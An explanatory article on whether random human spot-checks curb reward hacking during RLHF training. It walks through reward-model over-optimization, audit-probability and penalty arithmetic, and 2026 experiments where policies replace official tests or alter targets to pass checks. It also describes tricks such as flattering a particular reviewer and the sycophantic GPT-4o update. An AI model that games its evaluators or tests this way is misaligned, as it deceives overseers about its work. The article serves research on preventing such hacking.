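# Can unpredictable human spot-checks resist optimization pressure better than automated reward models?

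## What are reward models, human spot-checks and optimization pressure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judgment. Human raters compare many pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Its predictions are imperfect, and training hard for high scores tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

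Human spot-checks are one proposed remedy. After the chatbot has produced its outputs, a random draw picks a few of them, a person examines those closely, and the verdicts feed back into training. The hope is that a model cannot game a judgment it cannot predict. Whether that hope is sound depends on what exactly is unpredictable, and on how training comes to exploit an evaluator in the first place. (An evaluator is whatever judges an output: a person, a reward model, another language model or a suite of software tests.)

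### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: people evaluate outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) adjusts the policy. Developers usually repeat these steps in rounds. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns prompts into outputs.

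In the usual feedback step, a rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the answer about scattering, and that choice is one data point.

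To turn such choices into scores, developers assume that every answer has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means raters prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The reward model is normally a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts it until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made.

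Then comes the policy's turn. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. KL divergence also serves as a rough gauge of optimization pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes towards whatever scores highest. Pressure does not require any training. In best-of-n sampling a developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the top score, and a larger n is more pressure.

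Other evaluators can replace the reward model. For mathematics and programming, a script can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a method that is now common for open-ended work such as medical advice. Someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt (a rubric), a language model judge marks which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted share becomes the reward. In all these cases, the training algorithm receives a number as the reward and makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

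One such algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt (Yang and colleagues used 16), and GRPO compares each answer with the others by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers pass a test and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the passing answers end up with +1.73 each and the failing ones with −0.58, so training makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. An evaluator therefore does no damage by overrating every answer in a group equally, but if it overrates only one, training moves the policy towards whatever that answer did.

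### Reward hacking and the over-optimization curve

Reward hacking is scoring well with the evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the examples of long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare tokens (fragments of text) that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model. A policy can also hack a rubric, for example by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which will satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. *RubricArmor* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues, uses the term more strictly, only for cases where raising the imperfect reward lowers the true objective.

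Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward gets better at earning high scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores no longer track quality.

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality during optimization requires an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both the proxy score, which the optimization was raising, and the gold score, the best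 available independent estimate of quality.

At first the two rose together. Then the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score flattened and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of real gain and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) is how quickly exploitation reduces it. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain falls to zero. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. In this setup, the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score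 at a given distance.

Their analysis of noise matters for any scheme built on randomness. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, well-behaved random error, selecting on it wastes some effort on answers that scored well by luck, but the gold score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so either the noise must have had more extreme values than this simple model allows, or the errors must have been tied to features that optimization could exploit.

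The same curve appears in models newer than those of 2022. In a 2026 run by Yang and colleagues on medical rubrics, the gold score peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. This pattern is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting on it cannot cause systematic harm. Errors cause harm when they coincide with behaviour that optimization favours.

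How much would more human data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the improvement over the starting policy, which grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The logarithm is discouraging. Once comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising their number to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. But the derivation assumes that the developer picks the pairs to compare in advance, with no information about which answers are good. Checks on what the policy is producing now fall outside that assumption, which leaves room for them to do better. It does not show that they will.

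### The case for random human checks

A reward model is a compressed record of thousands of human judgments, in the form of a function that returns one number. Reward models and spot-checks both rely on human judgment, so comparing them means comparing many stored judgments with a few fresh ones.

A reward model stores past human judgments and is inexpensive enough to run on every answer at every step of training. But the raters judged answers from an earlier version of the policy, so the reward model has to extrapolate to what the policy writes now. Developers therefore try to collect new comparisons on outputs from the current family of models, which is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical purchase of such data as six weeks of weekly batches, and counts about half a million dollars as a smaller contract. He also mentions that data collection for Llama 2 went through 14 stages.

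The strongest version of the spot-check proposal adds a strong verifier to a weak one. The weak verifier, such as a reward model, scores every output. With audit probability $p$, an output also goes to the strong verifier, a person with time, sources and tools, whose verdict overrides the weak verifier's score. The draw happens after the output is produced, so the policy cannot behave well only on the outputs that will be checked. The checker sees the policy's current behaviour, including tricks that did not exist when raters made the comparisons used to train the reward model. Because only a few outputs are checked, the person might be able to spend an hour on each instead of a minute. It would also be impractical to have a person check 60,000 candidate answers to find one that wrongly passes, which is how best-of-n sampling exploited the proxy reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

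One real-world case gives this mixed support. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it validate nearly anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. The training metrics had looked healthy, according to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of the same course. Offline benchmarks looked good too, and only expert testers had flagged that the model "felt off". The testers' fresh judgment caught what stored judgment had missed. But Lambert also reports that people in A/B tests, which try out two versions of a product on its users, preferred the flattering version, and their judgment was just as fresh as the testers'.

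Some of a reward model's errors may come from learning human preferences accurately. Raters tend to like long answers, neat formatting and agreement with their own views, and these preferences pass into the data and then into the policy. A shared bias is an error that most evaluators make in the same direction. A new human checker is likely to have it too, but may well not have a rater-specific bias, which is limited to one evaluator or a small group. Casper and colleagues go further, listing as a fundamental limit of RLHF that people can be misled, so a policy can game human evaluations as well.

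### Whether, who, and by what standard

"Unpredictable" can mean several things in this proposal, and its meaning often shifts within arguments for the proposal. A policy that summarizes medical studies can serve as an example.

It may be uncertain whether anyone will check a given summary. For example, if a random draw sends 5% of summaries to a reviewer, neither the policy nor anyone else can predict which ones. The reviewer may still be the same person every time, working from a published checklist.

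The unpredictability may lie in who does the checking. On Monday the summary goes to a pharmacist, who catches a wrong dose, and on Tuesday to an editor, who catches a muddled sentence. Even if somebody checks every summary, the policy still faces a mixture of tastes and blind spots.

Or the reviewer's standard may be unpredictable. The same reviewer might look for unsupported claims one week and missing side effects the next, or might judge by a sense of quality that no one has managed to write down.

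A scheme can have any of these kinds of unpredictability without the others. If a fixed set of software tests runs on a random tenth of programs, only the choice of programs is unpredictable, and a program that can fool the tests will pass whenever it is checked. A single critic with unguessable taste who reads everything makes only the standard unpredictable. Evidence for one kind of unpredictability therefore doesn't support the others, and when random audits work in an experiment, the reason may be the quality of the audits rather than the random selection.

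### What would count as resisting pressure better

Suppose two training runs have the same budget. One uses all its human labour for comparisons for a reward model, and the other uses part of it for random checks during training. The checks resist optimization pressure better if the gold score in the second run climbs higher, peaks later or falls less as the pressure grows.

Slower training can mimic this result. A policy that has learned less has also hacked less, so noisy or infrequent rewards might delay the downturn only because they slow all learning. The comparison is valid only at equal optimization pressure. KL divergence can measure that pressure while the training method stays the same, though Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. Yang and colleagues check for slower learning by confirming that their modified runs still earn about as much ordinary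 training reward as the unmodified one.

Equal budgets matter just as much, because a strong verifier nearly always beats a weak one when cost is ignored. Costs can differ widely even between two language models. In the rubric experiments, the gold judge cost twenty times as much as the training judge, too much to grade every answer. The gold score should come from an evaluator that supplied neither the comparisons nor the checks, and that preferably doesn't share the biases of those who did. If the raters, checkers and final graders all like confident prose, the gold score will rise as the answers get more confident, even if the answers don't improve.

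## Does unpredictability in itself stop a policy from gaming its evaluator?

A policy can learn to game an evaluator without predicting its individual judgments. If a habit raises the average score over thousands of outputs, reinforcement learning will reinforce it, even if nobody could have predicted the score of any single output.

### Training follows the average score

To see which errors a policy can exploit, it helps to split a score into parts. Let evaluator $j$ give output $y$ the score

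$$s_j(y) = q(y) + b(y) + c_j(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the output, $b$ is shared bias, $c_j$ is the bias specific to evaluator $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which varies when the same person judges the same output on different days and averages to zero.

Now suppose that a random draw decides who judges each output, and that the policy has no clue to the result. Training for the highest expected reward then means training on

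$$\mathbb{E}[s_j(y)] = q(y) + b(y) + \bar{c}(y)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the rater-specific bias averaged over the whole pool of evaluators. The noise has gone. Rater-specific bias has shrunk, since an error that only one evaluator in ten makes counts for a tenth of its size. Shared bias remains in full, because it is part of the score whichever evaluator comes up.

Suppose ten reviewers share the work of scoring the policy that summarizes medical studies. Trick A is a confident tone that glosses over gaps in the evidence. It adds 0.5 to every reviewer's score, but every reviewer also notices the drop in quality and subtracts 0.2. Trick B is a flattering reference to a guideline that one of the reviewers helped write. It adds 1.0 to that reviewer's score and nothing to the other nine, and all ten again subtract 0.2 for the lower quality.

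| | With the one reviewer | With the other nine | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick A | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Trick B, used every time | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Trick B, used only with the one reviewer | +0.8 | 0 | +0.08 |

Training reinforces Trick A however the reviewers are shuffled. Trick B loses 0.1 on average, so training discourages it. If two reviewers in ten had the weakness, Trick B would neither gain nor lose on average, and if three did, training would reinforce it.

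Choosing a reviewer at random therefore does protect against Trick B, but mainly through averaging rather than surprise. If all ten reviewers scored every summary and the developer used the mean, Trick B would lower the score by the same 0.1. The developer could even publish the list of reviewers and their odds of being chosen, as long as the policy can't tell who will judge the summary it is writing. If something in the prompt reveals the reviewer, the policy can save Trick B for the one who falls for it and gain 0.8 each time. How often real models pick up on such cues is an empirical question.

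The same arithmetic covers random audits. If a strong verifier's score $s$ replaces a weak verifier's score $w$ with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$(1-p)\,w(y) + p\,s(y)$$

which is what the policy would get if every output simply received that blend of the two scores. A trick that pays with both verifiers pays at any $p$. With a trick that fools only the weak one, it depends on $p$ and on how much a failed check costs. The random draw is still useful here. It spares the developer the labour of checking everything, and it gives the policy no cue to act on. If reviewers checked only summaries of cancer trials, the policy could learn to be careful about cancer and careless about everything else.

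This averaging rule is exact for the simplest algorithms but only approximate for GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of answers. Suppose one reviewer marks a group of 16 answers that are equally good, except that one of them uses Trick B. After rescaling, that answer gets +3.87 if the reviewer has the weakness and −3.87 if not, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Trick A would get +3.87 from every reviewer. GRPO therefore reinforces Trick B on average only if more than half of the reviewers have the weakness, instead of a fifth. But in this setting GRPO would also reinforce a trick that lowers the average reward, such as one that gains 0.1 with six reviewers in ten and loses 1.0 with the other four.

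### Noise slows all learning, good and bad

Noise cancels out in the long run, but training runs are finite, so one might hope that noisy judgments at least delay the learning of tricks. They do. Suppose a trick changes the average score by $\Delta$ and individual scores scatter around their averages with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparing $n$ outputs that use the trick with $n$ that don't, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true gap to stand out by two standard errors takes about

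$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

outputs of each kind. With $\sigma = 1$, Trick A and its gap of 0.3 need about 90. Doubling the noise to $\sigma = 2$ raises this to about 360. Training is not a significance test, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how fast a policy learns, but the proportions carry over.

But the same formula applies to real improvements. Suppose checking the dosage figures would raise the average score by 0.1. Because the number of outputs needed scales with the inverse square of the gap, learning this habit takes nine times as many outputs as learning Trick A, about 800 at the lower noise level and 3,200 at the higher one. If a run has time for 1,000 outputs of each kind, the policy can learn both the trick and the improvement with $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 2$ it can learn only the trick, so adding noise to the judgments makes the outcome worse.

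Noise hides small gains in score before large ones, whether the gains come from tricks or from honest work. When tricks raise the score less than honest work does, as they sometimes do, noise will hide the tricks first.

### Why fresh judgments help

Random rating errors average out only if they are new each time. Suppose a rater makes a random mistake while labelling comparisons for a reward model. The reward model learns from it, and the error becomes a fixed part of the scoring function, present at every step of training, which the policy can learn to exploit. A person who checks a new output may also make a mistake, but probably a different one each time. Fresh checks therefore have an advantage over stored ones, even if the people doing them are no more careful. Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons gave better gold scores fits this account, since a larger sample leaves fewer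 accidental errors to exploit.

Statisticians know this problem from analysts' repeated use of the same test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who builds a model on training data and checks it against a holdout set, a sample kept back for testing. The first check is trustworthy, but if the analyst keeps adjusting the model in response to the results and checking it again, the model eventually fits chance patterns in the holdout set too. They cite a simulation by Freedman in which none of the candidate variables is related to the outcome. An analyst who keeps the variables that look promising and runs a regression on the same data will still find "significant" relationships.

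The risk of a misleading answer depends on how much the analyst has learned about the holdout set. If the analyst has received $k$ yes-or-no replies, they can have led to at most $2^k$ different next questions. Suppose each of those questions would have a probability $\delta$ of producing a misleading answer on a fresh sample. Then the question the analyst actually asks has a probability of at most $2^k\delta$ of producing one on the holdout set. If $\delta$ is one in a million, this bound rises to about one in a thousand after ten replies, and after twenty it exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

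Dwork and colleagues propose revealing as little as possible about the holdout set. The analyst sends each question to an algorithm, Thresholdout, which alone has access to that set. The answer to each question must be an average between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout computes this average on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold (say, 0.01 with a little random noise added), it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

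For all the answers to $m$ questions to lie within $\tau$ of the truth, except with probability $\delta$, the holdout set needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau^2}\,\sqrt{B}$$

examples, leaving out constants and a slowly growing factor. The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so a holdout set can survive an enormous number of them as long as few expose overfitting. Precision is expensive, since halving $\tau$ takes four times the data.

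Deliberate randomness helps here because the noise stops the analyst from learning the quirks of a particular sample. A developer could use the same method to protect a hidden set of human judgments used to monitor a training run. The method is less suited to providing rewards, since Thresholdout is safe because it reveals so little, and reinforcement learning normally returns a score for every output. The theorem also guarantees accuracy only with respect to the average over the population from which the sample came, so the method prevents overfitting to a few judgments but doesn't remove bias that reviewers share. If nearly all reviewers prefer confident prose, even a perfectly protected holdout set will accurately reflect that preference.

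### Randomized defences against adversarial images

Computer vision researchers have tried using unpredictability to defend against optimization. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers find these alterations by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels increase the classifier's error fastest. Some defenders randomly resized each image before classifying it, or randomly switched off parts of the network. This changed the gradient each time an attacker computed it, so standard attacks failed and the defences appeared strong.

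They did not last. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assumed an attacker who knows the classifier and the odds of each random change, but not which change will come up. Their attack on randomized inputs rests on one line of calculus:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla f(t(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ is a random change to it, and $f$ is the classifier's output. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker samples random changes, computes a gradient for each, and follows their average.

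Of nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in 2018, seven seemed strong because their gradients misled attackers, some through randomness and some in other ways. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. A defence that randomly resized and padded the images and another that randomly pruned the network's internal signals both ended with 0% accuracy on attacked images. According to *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), attackers beat the pruning defence by computing the expected value over multiple queries, a description that would fit reinforcement learning just as well.

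The parallel is imperfect because these attackers could compute gradients through the classifier and needed to fool it on only one image at a time. A policy in training receives only scores and has to find habits that work across many prompts. This slows the search but doesn't change which habits score well on average.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the attacker looks for a single alteration that works whichever random change comes up. Following the average gradient would therefore fail if no such alteration existed, and the same limit separates Trick A from Trick B. Random resizing failed as a defence because the classifier had much the same weaknesses at every size.

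Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients, repeatedly attacks the classifier and trains it on the altered images until it classifies them correctly. On the same dataset and with alterations of the same size, it kept 47% accuracy, while the pruning defence fell to zero. Adversarial training removes some of the classifier's weaknesses, while the randomized defences only made them harder to find. The equivalent for a reward model would be to correct it using the verdicts from spot-checks, and the benefit would come from the content of those verdicts rather than from the unpredictability of the checks.

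Researchers in this field have since become suspicious of randomness. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), anyone who proposes a randomized defence must now show that its success does not come from obscured gradients. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, including an attack that keeps failing even when it may change the image without limit. No classifier can withstand unlimited changes, so the attack itself must be flawed. Experiments on spot-checks could use a similar test by planting a flaw that every checker shares. If the policy never finds the planted flaw, the run was too short or too noisy to show whether spot-checks resist optimization.

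### Exams, hospitals and risk aversion

People who design tests and targets for other people have long recommended keeping them uncertain about how they will be assessed. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates will study the whole syllabus if they can't know which part the examiners will choose. In 2004 Bevan and Hood made the same case for English hospitals, which had learned to game a published list of performance indicators.

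Manheim (2023) gives a broader version of the argument in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Candidates for tenure who do not know which metrics a committee will use have less opportunity to distort them. A secret metric can still motivate people if they understand the goal and work towards what they expect to be measured. An evaluator can also choose the metric after seeing the work, and so ignore or punish any gaming they find. Alternatively, the evaluator can assign random weights to a list of known measures, which lowers the average reward for gaming any one of them.

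The argument from random weights also applies to a trained policy. Suppose a reviewer has time to check each summary against only one of ten criteria. If the reviewer always checks the citations, the policy will learn to perfect its citations and neglect everything else. If the reviewer instead picks a criterion at random each time, each one counts for a tenth of the average reward. Checking every summary against all ten would give the same incentive but take ten times as long. Random selection lets a small amount of human work cover many criteria, which is the best theoretical reason for spot-checks.

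Manheim's caveats matter more for a policy than for a person. A metric becomes less secret as people receive rewards and work out what earns them, so *Building less-flawed metrics* recommends using a secret metric once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam papers. A policy in reinforcement learning receives rewards continually. Adding more measures achieves little if the same exploit defeats all of them. For example, testing students in extra subjects doesn't stop cheating. Random weights will usually match the real goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

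Ederer and colleagues go further than the exam argument and ask whether uncertainty can help even when the evaluator measures everything. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. One task is harder for the worker, and only the worker knows which. The employer measures performance on each task, with some error, and pays according to a weighted sum. If the weights are public, the worker concentrates on whichever task pays better relative to its difficulty. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of public pay formulas will get both kinds of worker, those who find the first task harder and those who find the second harder, to put effort into both tasks.

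In the opaque scheme, a coin toss decides which task earns more, and the worker does not know the result while working. Someone who neglects one task will be badly paid half the time. A worker who dislikes risk therefore spreads the effort more evenly, as a kind of insurance. In the simplest case, where the coin selects one task and the employer pays one unit of money per unit of measured performance on it, the gap between the two efforts is

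$$\frac{\ln \lambda}{r}$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times as costly the harder task is and $r$ measures the worker's aversion to risk. Take $\lambda = 1.2$. With $r = 4$, the worker puts 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With $r = 1$ the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about $r = 0.4$ the worker drops the harder task altogether, and the coin toss has achieved nothing.

A policy that maximizes average reward is like a risk-neutral worker ($r = 0$). A reward of 1 half the time counts the same in training as a reward of 0.5 every time, so the policy gains nothing by hedging. Ederer and colleagues state that a risk-neutral worker would respond to the coin toss just as to a public formula with equal weights. They also prove that without enough risk aversion, the opaque scheme is strictly worse for the employer than a suitable transparent one.

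A developer could make the policy risk-averse, for example by transforming the reward so that a bad result lowers it more than an equally good result raises it. But then the lottery becomes unnecessary. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated public formula could create the same incentives as the coin toss, at lower cost. They set such formulas aside because people find them hard to understand, which is no obstacle for a training algorithm. If both measurements are available, the developer can reward the lower of the two. The lottery is worth having when measuring everything costs too much, as in Bentham's case.

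An earlier version of the paper, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014), contains a scheme that does not need risk aversion. The employer looks at both results, then applies whichever of the two pay formulas costs less. The more a worker favours one task, the less likely that task is to be the one that pays. With $r = 0$ in their equations, $\lambda = 1.2$ as before, and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two efforts differ by only about 0.02.

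The equivalent in a spot-check is a reviewer who reads the whole summary and then closely examines the part that looks weakest. This lowers the average reward for neglecting any part, so it works on a policy that is indifferent to risk, even one that knows the reviewer's method in advance. It works only if the reviewer can tell which part is weakest, because a flaw that no reviewer notices does not reduce the policy's reward.

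## Can a small share of random checks stop reward hacking during training?

In training experiments, randomly checking a quarter of the outputs has stopped reward hacking, and in one case checking a tenth was enough. But randomly checking a third has also failed to stop it. Much of the difference comes from the size of the penalty for a caught hack. A short calculation shows how large that penalty has to be.

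### The break-even audit probability

Suppose a hack earns reward $a$ if nobody checks it and $c$ if a reviewer catches it. An honest failure, meaning an answer that attempts the task and gets it wrong, earns $b$. Reviewers check each passing output with audit probability $p$, and recognize a hack with probability $s$ when they check one. A hack then earns on average

$$(1-ps)\,a + ps\,c$$

and hacking pays less than failing honestly when

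$$ps > \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

In a programming task, the reward might be 3.5 for passing the tests, 0.5 for failing honestly, and −2.5 for a caught hack. The threshold is then 3/6, so hacking has a lower expected reward than failing honestly only if reviewers catch more than half of hacks. A reviewer who recognizes every hack would have to check more than half of the passing programs, and one who recognizes 80% of hacks would have to check more than 62.5%. If a caught hack received 0.5, like any other failure, the threshold would be 1, and hacking would have the higher expected reward unless reviewers caught every hack.

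When the policy can attempt the problem and also include the hack as a fallback, hacking is best compared with honest failure, because the hack changes the result only when the solution is wrong, turning a failure into a pass.

A developer who can check only a few programs can compensate with a harsher penalty. With a perfect reviewer and the rewards above, the penalty must be below about −5.6 if 33% of passing programs are checked, below −26.5 if 10% are, and below −296.5 if 1% are.

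Inverse-probability weighting is a systematic way to choose the penalty. Survey statisticians have used the idea since 1952: if only one case in ten is examined, each examined case counts ten times, so that it stands for the nine that nobody looked at. To make hacks earn some target $t$ on average, the developer gives each caught hack

$$a + \frac{t-a}{p}$$

For $t = -2.5$ and $p = 0.1$, this comes to −56.5. A perfect reviewer who checks a tenth of the outputs then creates the same average reward as one who checks every output and gives −2.5 each time.

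The average loss is the same, but random checks make it noisier. At $p = 0.1$, a hack has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 60 points. The standard deviation of that loss is three times its average, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about ten times. This noise slows the learning of good behavior as well as bad.

Weighting also doesn't correct for hacks that a reviewer examined and missed. With an imperfect reviewer, the average reward for a hack is $a + s(t-a)$, whatever the audit probability. In the example, training still favors a hack that reviewers recognize less than half the time, even if they check every output. The developer could divide by $s$ as well, but $s$ varies from one hack to another, and a larger penalty has no effect on a hack that nobody recognizes.

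### Why the training record cannot expose accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that looking for suspicious patterns in the training data can't be guaranteed to work as a substitute for checks. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the 1s and 0s that a test suite or other automatic verifier gives. The proof assumes a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones.

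The proof works by swapping the "right" and "wrong" labels on two answers. Suppose the verifier accepts both X and Y as answers to the same problem, but only one is right. Whichever it is, the verifier gives each answer a 1, so training updates the policy in the same way and the policy produces the same answers. The complete record of prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients is therefore identical in both cases.

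A monitor that uses only this record must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. By the same reasoning, it cannot detect whether there are any hacks at all. A developer also cannot use the record to adjust training safely, because making Y rarer removes a hack in one case and a correct answer in the other. The usual KL penalty has the same problem. It limits how much more the policy can hack, but it doesn't distinguish moves towards hacks from moves away from them.

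The theorem applies to methods with no other source of information. Someone who reads a program and sees that it replaces its own tests has another source, and so does an auditor, whose verdict that X is right rules out every possibility in which X is wrong. That verdict would be just as informative if the auditor had chosen X deliberately. Random selection instead helps by giving every accepted output some chance of being checked, which inverse-probability weighting needs to be right on average.

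Starting the checks early may help. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, and each influences training in proportion to how often the policy produces it. In the simplest model, whichever is already more common therefore gains on the other. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a small set of prompts and answers. When hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. When hacks began as 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they began as 50%, correctness fell throughout, even though the reward kept rising.

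The remedy audits each accepted answer independently with probability $p$. It uses the audits to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would produce more hacks, counting each caught hack $1/p$ times, and then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The main version first removes any part of this move that would change the acceptance rate, so any drop in hacks must come with an equal rise in correct answers. Hacking falls only if the correction reduces it by more than the ordinary reward increases it.

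The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. The right answer has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also includes a hint in which the last two digits are right and at least one of the first ten is wrong, so copying the hint is a hack that passes the check with a wrong answer.

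Before training, 30.5% of the model's test answers were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2% and reduced the number of audits from about 293 per run to 72. Results after training are averages over five runs. A simpler version, which skipped the step that protects the acceptance rate, learned more slowly but ended with about the same correctness (96.1% with a quarter audited).

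Sparse random checks can provide enough information to reverse reward hacking, at least when the task has one obvious hack and the auditor never makes mistakes.

### Random checks against targeted checks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested random checks under harder conditions and got worse results. They trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters for 40 steps in two programming environments, starting from policies that already hacked about a quarter of the time.

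The LeetCode environment consists of programming problems. An earlier version appeared in *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025). The policy hacks this environment by replacing the official tests with its own, while the strong verifier runs the official tests. In Countdown-Code, the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The typical hack is to change the target to the value of the policy's own expression, while the strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

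LeetCode has the rewards used in the calculation above: 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for an honest failure. Countdown-Code gives 1.2 and 0.2. For caught hacks Li and colleagues chose what they call the reflected penalty,

$$c = 2b - a$$

which lies as far below the reward for failing as a successful hack lies above it. This gives −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code.

The reflected penalty suits GRPO because GRPO compares answers within a group. If 4 of 16 answers are hacks, the other 12 are honest failures, and nobody checks, each hack gets +1.68 after rescaling and each failure gets −0.56. (Li and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16.) If an auditor catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, the same reward as the failures, the policy learns nothing from the group. With the reflected penalty, each hack instead gets −1.68 and each failure +0.56,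 so training discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

The runs in the main comparison differed only in which outputs the auditor checked. In some runs, the auditor checked single outputs at random, and in others it checked whole groups of answers in random order. In the targeted runs, it also checked whole groups, but started with the groups in which the fewest answers had passed the weak verifier. The budget was 33% of passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. "Late hacking" is the share of outputs in the last ten steps that were hacks.

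| What the auditor checked | Penalty | Late hacking, LeetCode | Late hacking, Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 53% | – |
| Random single outputs | Reflected | 46–56% | – |
| Random groups | Reflected | 36–52% | 50% (one run) |
| Groups with fewest passes first | Reflected | 0–0.2% | Under 1% |
| Random single outputs | Scaled by 1/p | – | Under 1% |
| Random groups | Scaled by 1/p | Up to 3.4% | 0.4–2.2% |
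| Every passing output | Reflected | 0% | Under 2% |

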